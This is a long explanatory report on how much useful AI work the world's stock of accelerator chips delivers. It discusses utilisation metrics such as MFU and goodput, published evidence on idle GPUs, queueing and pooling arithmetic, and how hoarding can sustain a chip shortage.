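# Whether Better Utilisation and Compute Markets Expand the Supply of AI Compute

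## What is effective compute supply?

Effective compute supply is the amount of useful AI work that a stock of computer chips delivers in a given time. It is much smaller than rated capacity, which is the work the same chips would do if they all ran at top speed around the clock. Some chips sit in a warehouse because there isn't enough electricity to run them. Others break, have no job to run, or run one at a fifth of their top speed. Owners have paid for this unused capacity, even as buyers report shortages and rental prices rise.

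How much more AI work could the existing stock of chips do with better software, better scheduling and markets for spare chips? If it did more, would buyers order fewer new chips, the same number later, or more because AI work had become cheaper?

### Chips, operations and clusters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means combining those numbers with an input through billions of multiplications and additions. Accelerators are chips that do this arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium.

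Developers use accelerators for training, inference and research experiments. In training, a program runs data through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats, for weeks if the model is large. Inference means using the finished model to answer a question or write code.

The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The later B200 can do 2,250 trillion, according to *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on tuning training software.

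Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. By early 2026 the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million in 2025.

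A large model needs far more than one chip, so operators join thousands of them into a cluster with a fast network and give each chip part of the work. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a job on Google's TPUs cannot start until all the chips requested for it are available. If a job needs 1,000 chips and only 990 are free, it cannot use any of them.

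### From chips sold to useful work

A count of H100-equivalents is a count of peak speed on paper. To get from there to useful work, multiply by the share that survives each stage on the way:

effective supply = chips sold × share installed and powered × share healthy × allocation rate × MFU while allocated × (1 − share of work thrown away)

The allocation rate is the share of available accelerator-hours that a scheduler has assigned to jobs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) as the operations per second that the model's own computation achieves, divided by the chips' combined peak. Each share applies only to what remains after the earlier factors, so no loss counts twice.

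The numbers in the following table are invented, and leave out the deduction for wasted work.

| Factor | Value | Peak-speed chips remaining | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | | 100,000 | Chip designers, their factories and the buyers' budgets |
| Installed and powered | 0.8 | 80,000 | Data-centre builders and power companies |
| Healthy | 0.9 | 72,000 | The operator's repair staff and the hardware suppliers |
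| Allocation rate | 0.6 | 43,200 | Whoever runs the scheduler: a cloud company or its tenant |
| MFU while allocated | 0.35 | 15,120 | Engineers who write the model and the software that runs it |

So 100,000 chips do as much arithmetic as about 15,100 running at full speed, even though none of the individual shares looks especially low. If the owner raises the allocation rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, output rises by a third, to the equivalent of about 20,200 chips. At the old rates, the owner would need to buy about 33,000 more chips to get the same result. This assumes that the extra jobs run as efficiently as the old ones, which they may not. If a tenth of all the work turns out to be useless, the original 15,100 falls to about 13,600.

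The installed share can fall below 1 for reasons that better software can't fix, such as a lack of electricity. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon expected to receive around $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 alone, and was storing racks in warehouses because some of its American sites lacked the electricity to run them. The article relays internal emails that Business Insider had seen. An Amazon spokesperson called the storage "best business practice". The article shows that the installed share is below 1 at some sites, but it doesn't give the share of Amazon's chips in storage, so we can infer little about how far below 1 it is.

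Control over allocation is often split between the cloud company that owns the chips and the tenants that rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. A cloud company can have rented out every chip it owns and still have a low allocation rate, in the sense used here, because some of its tenants have not assigned jobs to theirs.

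Nvidia classifies the waste on its own research clusters in a similar way. It rates failed hardware and unassigned chips as infrequent problems, jobs that hold chips without using them as moderately common, and jobs that use their chips inefficiently as frequent. A cluster like that would have a much higher allocation rate than the 0.6 in the table, and most of the remaining gains would come from better software.

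### Busy time, allocation, MFU and goodput

People use the word "utilisation" for several of these quantities, but the figure they quote most often is busy time, which is not part of the product. Nvidia's monitoring software reports busy time as "GPU utilisation". Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (small programs on the chip) were executing. It does not measure how much of the chip the kernels occupied.

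*GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric* (Baviskar, 2025) describes a company that was training a language model. After the usual tuning, its chips showed 100% utilisation, but its engineers calculated a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of about 20%. An H100 has 132 processor blocks, and a kernel that runs continuously on one of them produces a reading of 100% while more than 99% of the blocks are idle. A kernel that only moves data to and from memory, without doing any arithmetic, produces the same reading.

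Memory traffic was a large part of the problem in this job. The engineers replaced chains of small kernels with single larger ones that pass less data through memory, and they changed how they split the model across the chips. MFU rose from 20% to 38%. Busy time did not reflect the improvement because it was already at 100%. Baviskar, whose firm sells software for managing such clusters, also reports a fourfold speed-up, but that is inconsistent with the MFU figures. With the same model on the same chips, speed rises in proportion to MFU, so it should have slightly less than doubled. The MFU figures are safer to rely on.

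The scheduler counted that job's chips as 100% allocated throughout because the company held them. Allocation only records who holds the chips, so it would have stayed at 100% even if the program had crashed and nobody had noticed.

MFU, too, is incomplete, because engineers usually measure it only while training steps are running. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, point out that a job could sustain 95% MFU on every step and still spend only 60% of its time training on new data. The 95% is hypothetical, but the 60% matches a job that they timed at Meta on 128 H100s. The job took 151.5 minutes and spent 90 of them training on new data. Compiling the program took 30 minutes, initialising it took 15, and the rest went on scheduling, repeated work and shutdown. Most of this overhead takes a fixed amount of time per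 start. A 51-minute start-up is 34% of a job that short and 0.2% of a three-week run, so the omission hardly matters for a long language-model run that seldom fails, but it matters a great deal for recommendation models that restart constantly.

Goodput counts only work that somebody can use. In training, that means progress the system keeps. Long runs periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and return to the latest one after a failure. Wongpanich and colleagues therefore exclude work done between the last checkpoint and the failure, even though the chips were allocated and busy, and may have been running at high MFU. In inference, goodput excludes responses that arrive after their time limit.

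The 0.35 in the table is an average over every hour for which jobs hold their chips, including start-up. A published MFU figure often covers only steady running, in which case it needs a further deduction before going into the formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, reports 21% in steady running and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts.

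### Why each gain has a ceiling

No share can exceed 1, because an operator cannot switch on more chips than it has bought or allocate more hours than there are. Raising a share can therefore multiply supply by at most 1 divided by the share's present value. A fleet at 0.6 allocation can gain at most two thirds, and a fleet at 0.95 can gain about 5%. Google's internal fleet is close to the second case. Wongpanich and colleagues report a scheduling score above 95% for jobs of every size, where the score is the share of fleet time in which jobs have all their chips at once.

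Allocating all capacity is usually the wrong target. Google deliberately leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. The only idle capacity available for other work is recoverable idle capacity, which can do useful work without breaking the owner's limits on delay, reliability or security.

The practical ceiling for MFU is much lower. The peak figure assumes that the arithmetic units are always busy, but in real models they constantly wait for data to come in from memory or for results to travel between chips. Engineers also have the chips repeat some calculations to save memory, which takes time but doesn't raise MFU, because MFU counts only the arithmetic the model needs. *Measuring MFU and job performance*, a guide from the accelerator rental company CoreWeave, puts well-tuned training near 40% for dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of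 text. Baviskar gives 35% to 45% for most language-model training. Inference is generally lower because memory speed tends to limit it before arithmetic capacity does. Good teams have reached about 40%, though nothing proves that this is a hard limit, and the Beam run's 21% shows that a recent project can finish well below it.

MFU also depends on which peak is used. *ATTUNE* lists the B200's peak as 2,250 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so the same measured speed gives half the MFU when divided by the 8-bit peak.

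If the hypothetical fleet reached these ceilings, with every chip powered, healthy and allocated and an MFU of 0.40, its output would equal that of 40,000 chips running at peak speed, about 2.6 times the starting point. An MFU of 0.45 would raise that to about three times. This gain is large, but an owner can make it only once. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025.

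Separate improvements also don't always multiply as neatly as the formula suggests. Google's engineers use their own formula, which multiplies one term for scheduling, one for the share of allocated time that yields saved progress, and one for how close the running program comes to its ideal speed. Wongpanich and colleagues note that when a job is waiting for its host computer to supply data, faster code on the accelerator raises the program-speed term but not total output, because the wait grows by as much as the computation shrinks. Ding and colleagues measured their gains from end to end partly for this reason. Across Meta's training fleet, the share of time spent on new data rose from about 80% to above 90%, which means roughly an eighth more training from the same machines.

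### Faster chips and leaner algorithms

A developer can also get more from each chip by buying better chips. At equal MFU, 100,000 B200s do about 2.3 times the 16-bit arithmetic of 100,000 H100s. This is ordinary new supply, counted in H100-equivalents as more chips sold, and the shares further down need not change.

Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same result with less arithmetic. In a 2019 talk on running AI workloads on Nvidia chips, Facebook engineers distinguished it from efficient execution, which aims to make full use of the hardware with the algorithm taken as given. They described execution as the job of systems engineers and algorithms as the job of machine-learning specialists, who can change what is computed.

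A model with a lower MFU can sometimes process more tokens (words or pieces of words) per chip. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less arithmetic than a dense model of the same total size. But it spends more time sending data between chips, and CoreWeave warns that models with many small experts have a much lower MFU than dense models of comparable size. In an invented example, a dense model with 100 billion parameters runs at 40% MFU, while a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size activates 20 billion and runs at 20% MFU. The second model does a fifth of the arithmetic per token at half the speed, so each chip processes two and a half times as many tokens. If its answers are as good, its owner is better off despite the lower MFU.

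The formula counts arithmetic, so it misses this kind of gain. The ceilings do not apply to it either, because they come from shares that cannot exceed 1, and nobody has established the minimum arithmetic a given answer requires. The distinction matters less for the demand question, since a customer who pays by the answer may see a lower price in either case.

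## How much AI compute is idle or poorly used?

Published figures for how much AI hardware is in use range from 5% to above 95%. The lowest is for ordinary companies that rent chips in the cloud. The highest is for Google's internal fleet, where engineers count time as used once a job has all its requested chips. Most of the gap comes from differences in whose chips people measured and what they counted as use. Some of the people who produce these figures also sell products that look more attractive when chips are idle.

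### Companies that rent chips in the cloud

The 5% figure comes from Cast AI (2026), a company that sells software for cutting cloud bills. It took readings from organisations that run Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning work to machines, on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. The GPU readings run to April 2026, and all come from before the organisation switched on Cast AI's automation. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, reports a sample of 23,000 clusters.

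Direct measurements are better evidence than opinions, but this sample probably over-represents waste, because companies that already use their chips well have little reason to sign up with a firm that promises to improve utilisation. The number of clusters with GPUs may also be far below 23,000, since much of the report is about ordinary processors, which averaged 8% use. Some of the GPUs are also much less powerful than others. Cast AI discusses Nvidia's T4, a 2018 chip with about a fifteenth of an H100's 16-bit speed, alongside H100s and H200s. A T4 that is used only occasionally is idle hardware, but using it fully would add little capacity for training large models.

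The method of averaging could matter even more. Cast AI describes the 5% as an average across clusters in one place and as a fleet-wide average in another. The two can differ widely, and only the fleet-wide average, taken per chip, is relevant to supply. One cluster in the sample had 136 H200s and sustained 49% utilisation. If it were combined with nine hypothetical clusters of four chips each, all at 1%, the average would be about 6% per cluster but 39% per chip.

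It is also unclear what the 5% measures. In one of the report's examples, "GPU utilization" rises from about 100% to between 200% and 300% after several programs begin to share each chip. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so that figure must compare the number of chips that programs requested with the number that physically existed. The 5% must measure something else, probably something close to the share of time that chips are busy. If so, these companies' model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) would be even lower.

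Sherman (2026), who works for the spare-GPU marketplace io.net, stretches the 5% figure to cover companies in general in *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*. Average use would be 5% if 95% of the chips were always idle and the rest ran at full capacity, but also if every chip ran at full capacity for 72 minutes a day. The difference matters most to a marketplace, because a chip is easy to rent out if it is free all week but not if its owner needs it at unpredictable times. Cast AI found that use varies widely within the day and between weekdays and weekends, so owners need at least some of the chips at unpredictable times.

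The technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 102 people in September for its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), so its figures are self-reported, not measured. Respondents worked at or advised organisations with at least 100 employees. Among those running AI in production, 81% said that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the pooled result for July, August and September. Across those months, 79% of 385 respondents reported GPUs idle at least half the time, and the monthly figure stayed between 77% and 81%. Of the respondents who reported this much idle time, 70% planned to add, expand or replace an AI computing platform within a year.

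VentureBeat doesn't sell optimisation software, so it has less at stake than Cast AI, but few of its respondents may have measured how busy their chips were. Only 22% of the September respondents said they rigorously track the return on their AI infrastructure, and few of the others are likely to have good data on chip activity. The survey also counts companies, so a firm with eight GPUs counts as much as one with 8,000. And "idle half the time" is ambiguous. 机器之心 treats it as equivalent to average utilisation of 50% or less, but a chip that runs all day at half speed fits only the second description.

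So the 79% can't be converted into a share of capacity. But it is consistent with Cast AI's readings, and because the two methods have different flaws, it is fairly safe to conclude that many ordinary companies use their GPUs lightly.

### A closer look at a university cluster

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, studied a much smaller sample far more carefully. The Princeton University academics monitored 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs on the university's shared research cluster for ten days in autumn 2024, when 150 users ran 7,399 jobs. They published the results about two years later, in October 2026.

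Ten times a second, the monitoring tool recorded the share of an A100's 108 processor blocks that had work on them. This measure avoids the main flaw of busy time. Half of the jobs averaged below 5%, and more than 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the chip's memory.

Yet the average for the whole cluster was 29%. The two results are compatible because counting by job gives a 30-second job the same weight as one that lasts all night. Jobs that never used their GPU made up 18% of the total, but most of them ended within a minute, and together they took less than 3% of the GPU time that users had reserved. The 29% figure is the relevant one for supply. It is also an upper limit on the share of peak arithmetic that the cluster achieved, because a block with work on it counts as in use even though it may be waiting for data.

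The study by Sheinberg and colleagues is good evidence about shared university clusters, but weak evidence about companies like OpenAI. Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering accounted for 61% of the reserved GPU time, and computer science for 5%. About 95% of jobs asked for a single GPU, whereas a large training run needs thousands at once. Sheinberg and colleagues presume that clusters dedicated to AI run much more multi-GPU work.

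### What 11% at xAI means

The only widely quoted figure for a leading lab comes from a leak. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and had recently achieved an MFU of about 11%. Its source had seen the figure in an internal memo that Business Insider had reported on earlier. A researcher at a rival firm called 11% appallingly low and said most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40%. The researcher may be biased, but 40% matches what engineers elsewhere report for well-tuned training.

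Many readers wrongly took the figure to mean that 89% of xAI's chips were switched off. 虎嗅网's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, makes a similar mistake when it says that a company with a $500 million cluster and an MFU of 10% has $450 million of idle computing power.

The missing 89% is how far the cluster fell short of its peak speed, not the share of its chips that sat idle. Every chip could have been powered on, assigned a job and busy 100% of the time.

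A fairer comparison is with 40% utilisation. At 11%, xAI's 500,000 GPUs do as much useful arithmetic as 55,000 running at full speed. At 40%, they would do as much as 200,000, or about 3.6 times their current output. The shortfall is equivalent to leaving nearly three quarters of a well-run cluster unused. Neither xAI nor anyone else could realistically have used the remaining 60% of the peak. The 虎嗅网 article's estimate of a sixfold gain assumes that good teams reach 60% to 70%, and few real projects could hope for a gain that large.

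The cause of xAI's low figure is less clear. The Information points out that training is "bursty" because researchers run a job, then pause to study the results before starting another. But a pause between jobs wouldn't lower MFU as engineers usually measure it. The memo may have averaged over all hours on all chips, in which case its figure would also reflect the allocation rate. The 11% could then come from an allocation rate of 30% and an MFU of 37%, or from an allocation rate of 95% and an MFU just under 12%. In the first case xAI needed more jobs or a better scheduler, and in the second it needed better training software.

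xAI later agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This fits the first explanation a little better, but a company may also rent out chips that it was using if the price is high enough.

### Chips sold but not yet running

These figures cover only installed chips. In the same article, Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million of them were operating. The group's earlier count of chips sold, from early 2026, was lower, at more than 15 million.

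Epoch AI estimated the number of chips in operation from industry sales, assuming a delay between sale and first use. With a delay of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million. With a delay of two quarters, the number falls to about 12 million. If these delays are right, around 60% to 80% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The assumed delays are based partly on CoreWeave, which disclosed an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. The delay can be longer than the installation time because Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company has received anything, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer.

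Fast growth would produce most of the gap of 4 to 8 million even if no hardware had been forgotten. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which works out at about 32% a quarter. At that rate, if every chip starts running exactly three months after its sale, 24% of all the chips ever sold are not yet running. If the stock were growing by 20% a year, the same delay would leave less than 5% not yet running. The installed share should therefore rise by itself when growth slows, which makes it a poor measure of waste.

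Epoch AI argues in the article that people outside the leading labs are using much of the world's AI computing power. 虎嗅网 misreads the title as saying that labs have bought computing power faster than they can use it. The five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's operating supply. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to cloud customers, to image, biology and robotics models, and to the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

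*Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) makes the broad claim that large numbers of AI chips are in storage. Zitron sells subscriptions to a newsletter that is fiercely critical of the AI boom. The best specific case is Amazon, though the popular account of it has become exaggerated. The headline of *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) gives $5 billion as the value of the idle servers, but in TechSpot's account that was the value of one month's expected deliveries.

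Even the larger reading, $5 billion, amounts to less than 2% of the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Sheinberg and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. At $30,000 each, $5 billion buys about 170,000 of them, or some 380,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon would have to store about a year of such deliveries, without installing any, to match even the lower end of Epoch AI's gap.

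Other cloud companies may also be short of power, but there is no good evidence that a large share of the world's AI chips sits in warehouses for long periods. CoreWeave's shorter installation times are evidence against this, at least for 2025.

### Where each figure belongs

Compute is also lost when operators discard work that chips have already done. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia estimates failures and restarts use 10% of a data centre's power, and that as little as 60% goes to AI work. Nvidia sells hardware and software that it markets as more efficient, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The figures are also shares of electricity, some of which goes to cooling and uses no chip time, so neither can go directly into the formula for effective supply.

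| Source | Figure | What it covers | Place in the supply formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 12 to 16 million of 20 million H100-equivalents operating | World stock at the end of 2025, from assumed delays | Share installed and powered: 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Cast AI | 5% average GPU utilisation | Cloud tenants, up to April 2026 | How active the chips are, probably close to busy time; not a factor in the formula |
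| VentureBeat | 79% of respondents report GPUs idle at least half the time | 385 people, July to September 2026 | Allocation and activity mixed together; a share of companies, not of chips |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 29% of processor blocks active | 319 GPUs at one university, autumn 2024 | Upper limit on health, allocation and MFU multiplied together |
| The Information | About 11% MFU | xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, 2026 | MFU, possibly multiplied by the allocation rate |
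| Cawley | 10% of power lost to failures and restarts | Data centres, as described by Nvidia in 2026 | Work thrown away, but as a share of electricity |

Multiplying the figures in the table together would be a mistake. They describe different fleets, and some of them cover the same loss twice.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no hyperscaler or leading lab has published how much of the total capacity of the chips it has bought goes to useful work. Google's engineers have reported how well they schedule their internal fleet, Meta's have reported how much training time is spent on new data, and xAI's model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) leaked, but each of these measures covers only part of overall utilisation. There is no comparable fleet-wide figure for Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic.

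This matters because a few companies hold much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of it and Meta about a tenth. If companies like those in Cast AI's sample hold a tenth of the world's chips and use them at 5%, while everyone else manages 60% on the same measure, the world average is about 55%. If they hold half of the chips, the average drops to about 33%. Nobody has published the share they actually hold, so we can't tell which figure is closer. Nor has anyone measured how much of the idle time is recoverable and how much is a reserve that owners need.

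### How chips can be sold out and idle at once

Buyers had good reason to talk of a shortage for much of 2026. Epoch AI wrote in May that hourly GPU prices had risen by about 30% that year. Cast AI notes that Amazon raised the price of reserved H200s by 15% in January. Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps said the shortage had spread to ordinary processors and memory while capacity that companies had paid for sat idle (Stevens, *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, 3 December 2026). ScaleOps and Cast AI both sell software for this problem.

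The processors in Princeton's cluster averaged 29% utilisation, yet the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. The scheduler allocates whole GPUs, so if a job uses 5% of its GPU, no other job in the queue can use the remaining 95%. A cluster can therefore be called "full" because all its GPUs are allocated, even when much of their capacity is unused.

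In the cloud, the company that has sold out of GPUs is also not the one leaving them idle. Suppose Amazon rents its last 100 GPUs to a retailer, which uses them at 5%. Amazon gets paid the same however little the retailer uses them, and it has none left for the next customer. Only the retailer can free up the GPUs, and it may prefer to keep paying for them. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's co-founder, says that giving up capacity you might not get back feels riskier than overpaying. Gil adds that this hoarding worsens the shortage and raises prices, which presumably gives everyone else more reason to hoard.

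The idle chips may also be the wrong product. Many companies want the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which they can rent by the token but can't install on their own GPUs, as 机器之心 explains. A company's GPUs can therefore sit idle while its AI bill grows quickly. This would help explain VentureBeat's seemingly strange finding that 70% of the under-users plan to add or change platforms. Of those, 90% were looking at public clouds and model providers, and only 8% at expanding their own clusters. Some of the new platforms may replace old ones.

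AI compute may no longer be "sold out". The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November 2026, describes a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. If prices keep falling, companies have less reason to hold on to chips they hardly use, and some of that capacity may return to the market. Cast AI's GPU data end in April, when prices were still rising, so they can't show whether this has begun.

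## Why do owners leave expensive chips idle?

Some idle chips serve a purpose. A chatbot company keeps spare capacity so that it can still answer quickly when demand spikes, and the operator of a long training run keeps spare machines to replace ones that break. Other idle chips benefit nobody, such as those still assigned to a program that has crashed. Hoarded chips are the hardest to classify, because hoarding can make sense for one company and still hurt everyone else.

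### Waiting times at high load

Requests arrive at irregular moments, so a queue can form even when a chip is fast enough to handle them all on average. Take a single chip that handles one request at a time, and call the share of time it spends working its load. In the simplest textbook model, where both the gaps between requests and the time each request takes vary at random, the average time from arrival to answer is

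mean time in system = service time ÷ (1 − load)

A new request waits one service time for each request already in the system, then takes one service time itself. If the mean time in the system is T, the average number of requests already there is the arrival rate times T. The arrival rate times the service time is the load, so T = service time + load × T, which rearranges to T = service time / (1 − load).

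If an answer takes two seconds to compute, the average user waits 4 seconds for it when the chip is at 50% load, 20 seconds at 90% and 40 seconds at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more work out of the chip but doubles the average wait, so an owner who has promised fast answers will stop well short of full load.

Real AI servers differ from this model in ways that partly offset each other. The biggest difference is that they process many requests at once, in a batch. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) models each step of the computation as a fixed time plus a small addition for every active request. Suppose the fixed part is 10 milliseconds and each request adds 0.5. A lone user gets a token every 10.5 milliseconds. With 40 users, each gets one every 30 milliseconds, but the chip produces 14 times as many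 tokens in total. Delay therefore rises much more gently than in the textbook model, at least until the chip's memory is full. Batching also means that spare capacity on an inference server often consists of empty places in the batch, on a chip that is always running.

Memory fills up because the server stores each request's intermediate results, known as the KV cache, until the answer is complete. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) puts the cache at about 2.3 gigabytes for one 512-token request to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the server can't set aside exactly the right amount of memory.

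Real traffic is also burstier than in the textbook model. Ramani and Tantawi point to a 213-day record of requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, in which burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. At the same average load, burstier traffic causes longer waits, so the owner needs more spare capacity.

Researchers tested the effect of spare capacity by quadrupling the load on a cluster of H100s and letting a program decide how many copies of a model to run. Their own program, which tries to keep delays within set limits, exceeded a limit in 7 of 127 checks. An existing program that considers only throughput exceeded one in 27 of 128, while running 4% fewer copies in one comparison and 28% fewer in the other. The existing program would score better on a count of idle chips, but it exceeded the delay limits about four times as often.

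### Why one large pool needs fewer spare chips

Owners can cut the slack without making anyone wait longer if they share it. A common rule for sizing a pool of chips is

capacity = load + β√load

Here load is the number of chips the work would keep busy full time, and β measures how cautious the owner is. The square root appears because random fluctuations in demand grow more slowly than demand itself. When one user is unusually busy, another is probably quiet. With β = 2, about 3% of jobs arrive when every chip is busy.

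Suppose ten teams each have a load of 10 chips. Each team needs 10 + 2√10, or about 16.3 chips, which makes about 163 in all (170 if each team rounds up to a whole chip). A single pool with a load of 100 needs 100 + 2√100 = 120. The pool does the same work with at least 43 fewer chips, and an average of 83% of its chips are busy, instead of 61%. A pool with a load of 10,000 would need only 10,200 chips, which helps to explain why a company like Google can keep a much larger share of its chips busy than a company with a few dozen GPUs can.

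The opposite extreme is to give each person a separate machine. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes research students who each have a machine and use it intensively during an experiment but hardly at all in between. The paper puts average utilisation at typically below 30%, though this is an expectation and not a measurement.

Pooling saves much less when everyone is busy at the same time. If each of the ten teams sees its load double to 20 every morning, the shared pool needs about 228 chips, compared with the 289 they would need separately. At night, when the total load falls back to 100, more than half of the pool is idle.

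Hardware can also be incompatible. In Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, the customer says that all the GPUs in one training run typically have to be identical. Fifty spare A100s and fifty spare H100s are therefore little help to someone who needs a hundred chips for one run. The customer trains on reserved GPUs at one cloud company and does most inference at another, so spare chips at the first can't easily handle a surge in inference demand at the second.

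Sometimes chips sit idle because the data can't be moved to them. Dell's *Why Expensive GPUs Sit Idle* mentions regulation and national rules on where data may be kept. Dell sells storage systems for this problem, but the constraint is real. If a hospital's records have to stay in the building, an idle GPU in another country can't be used to analyse them.

### Reserves for peaks and failures

The staffing rule covers ordinary random variation, but owners also have to plan for sudden jumps in demand. AI agents make these jumps more common because an agent may start many programs at once and then wait. Stevens reports that ScaleOps saw one customer's workload go from zero to 42 CPUs (ordinary processors) in under a minute and then fall idle again. An owner who has enough hardware for such peaks will have idle hardware most of the time, and one who doesn't must be able to get more within seconds.

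Protection against failures can take up even more capacity. Suppose a service needs 300 chips and has to survive the loss of any one of its data centres. With four data centres, each must have 100 chips so that the other three can carry the load. That makes 400 chips, a quarter of them idle even at the busiest hour. With two data centres, the owner needs 600 and half are idle.

In training, one broken server can stop thousands of others, because they all work on the same step together. In a run on 1,000 servers, a failure that takes two hours to repair wastes 2,000 server-hours if there is no spare and the software can't carry on with fewer machines. Keeping 20 spares idle uses up that many server-hours in about four days. If a server fails every day, the idle spares waste about a quarter as many server-hours as the failures would without them.

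### Hoarding and the option to use a chip later

A company may also keep an idle chip because it might need it later. In economic terms, it is paying for an option, which is the right to use the chip without any obligation to do so. The option's value depends on how likely the company is to need the chip, how hard it would be to rent another, and how much it would lose by going without.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a price of $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, keeping 64 of them for three months costs about $325,000. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of needing its 64 idle GPUs after three months, and would lose $1 million if it needed them and couldn't get any. If the chance of finding no replacement is 5%, the expected loss from giving them up is $25,000, so it should let them go. If that chance is 80%, the expected loss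 is $400,000, so it should keep them.

Early 2026 was much closer to the second situation. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Customers with on-demand GPUs kept them even after prices rose, though they could hand them back at any time. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells price data, so it profits from an active market, but it is also well placed to know who has capacity.

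This behaviour can sustain a shortage. Suppose there are 1,000 chips in the world and companies need 900 of them for current work. If chips are easy to rent, each company holds 10% more than it needs. Together they hold 990, which leaves a few on the market, and chips stay easy to rent. If companies worry that chips will be hard to rent, each wants 25% more than it needs. Together they want 1,125, so none are left to rent and the shortage justifies their worry. The number of chips and the amount of work are the same in both cases.

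No single company can fix this by giving up its spare chips, because another company would take them, the shortage would go on, and the first company would have nothing in reserve for its next busy day. In TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*, Debo Ray of DevZero, which sells software to reduce this kind of waste, says that holding on to capacity makes sense when it is hard to get back. That is a good reason for an individual owner to keep idle chips, but it doesn't make the overall outcome efficient.

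Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at Forrester Research, is more sceptical in the same article. Nguyen thinks few companies other than hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI start-ups have enough uses for AI to justify buying extra GPUs. A company with few uses for AI might have a 5% chance of needing the 64 GPUs in the earlier example, instead of 50%. Letting them go would then cost it at most $50,000 on average, even if it could find no replacement at any price, so paying $325,000 to hold them would be a mistake however bad the shortage is.

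It is hard to say how much of the 2026 shortage came from hoarding. SemiAnalysis mostly blames fast-growing demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. It also notes that AI labs renewed contracts for their older clusters, which kept those chips off the market. But a lab that is using its chips isn't hoarding them. Hoarding probably made the shortage worse without being its main cause.

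A shortage of this kind can quickly become a glut. If current work in the example falls 13%, from 900 chips to 780, even nervous companies want only 975 of the 1,000 chips, so some become available. Once they relax and return to a 10% reserve, they hold 858 and 142 are free. A similar change may have begun. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that people who buy and sell GPU time have the impression that some developers committed to more servers than they need.

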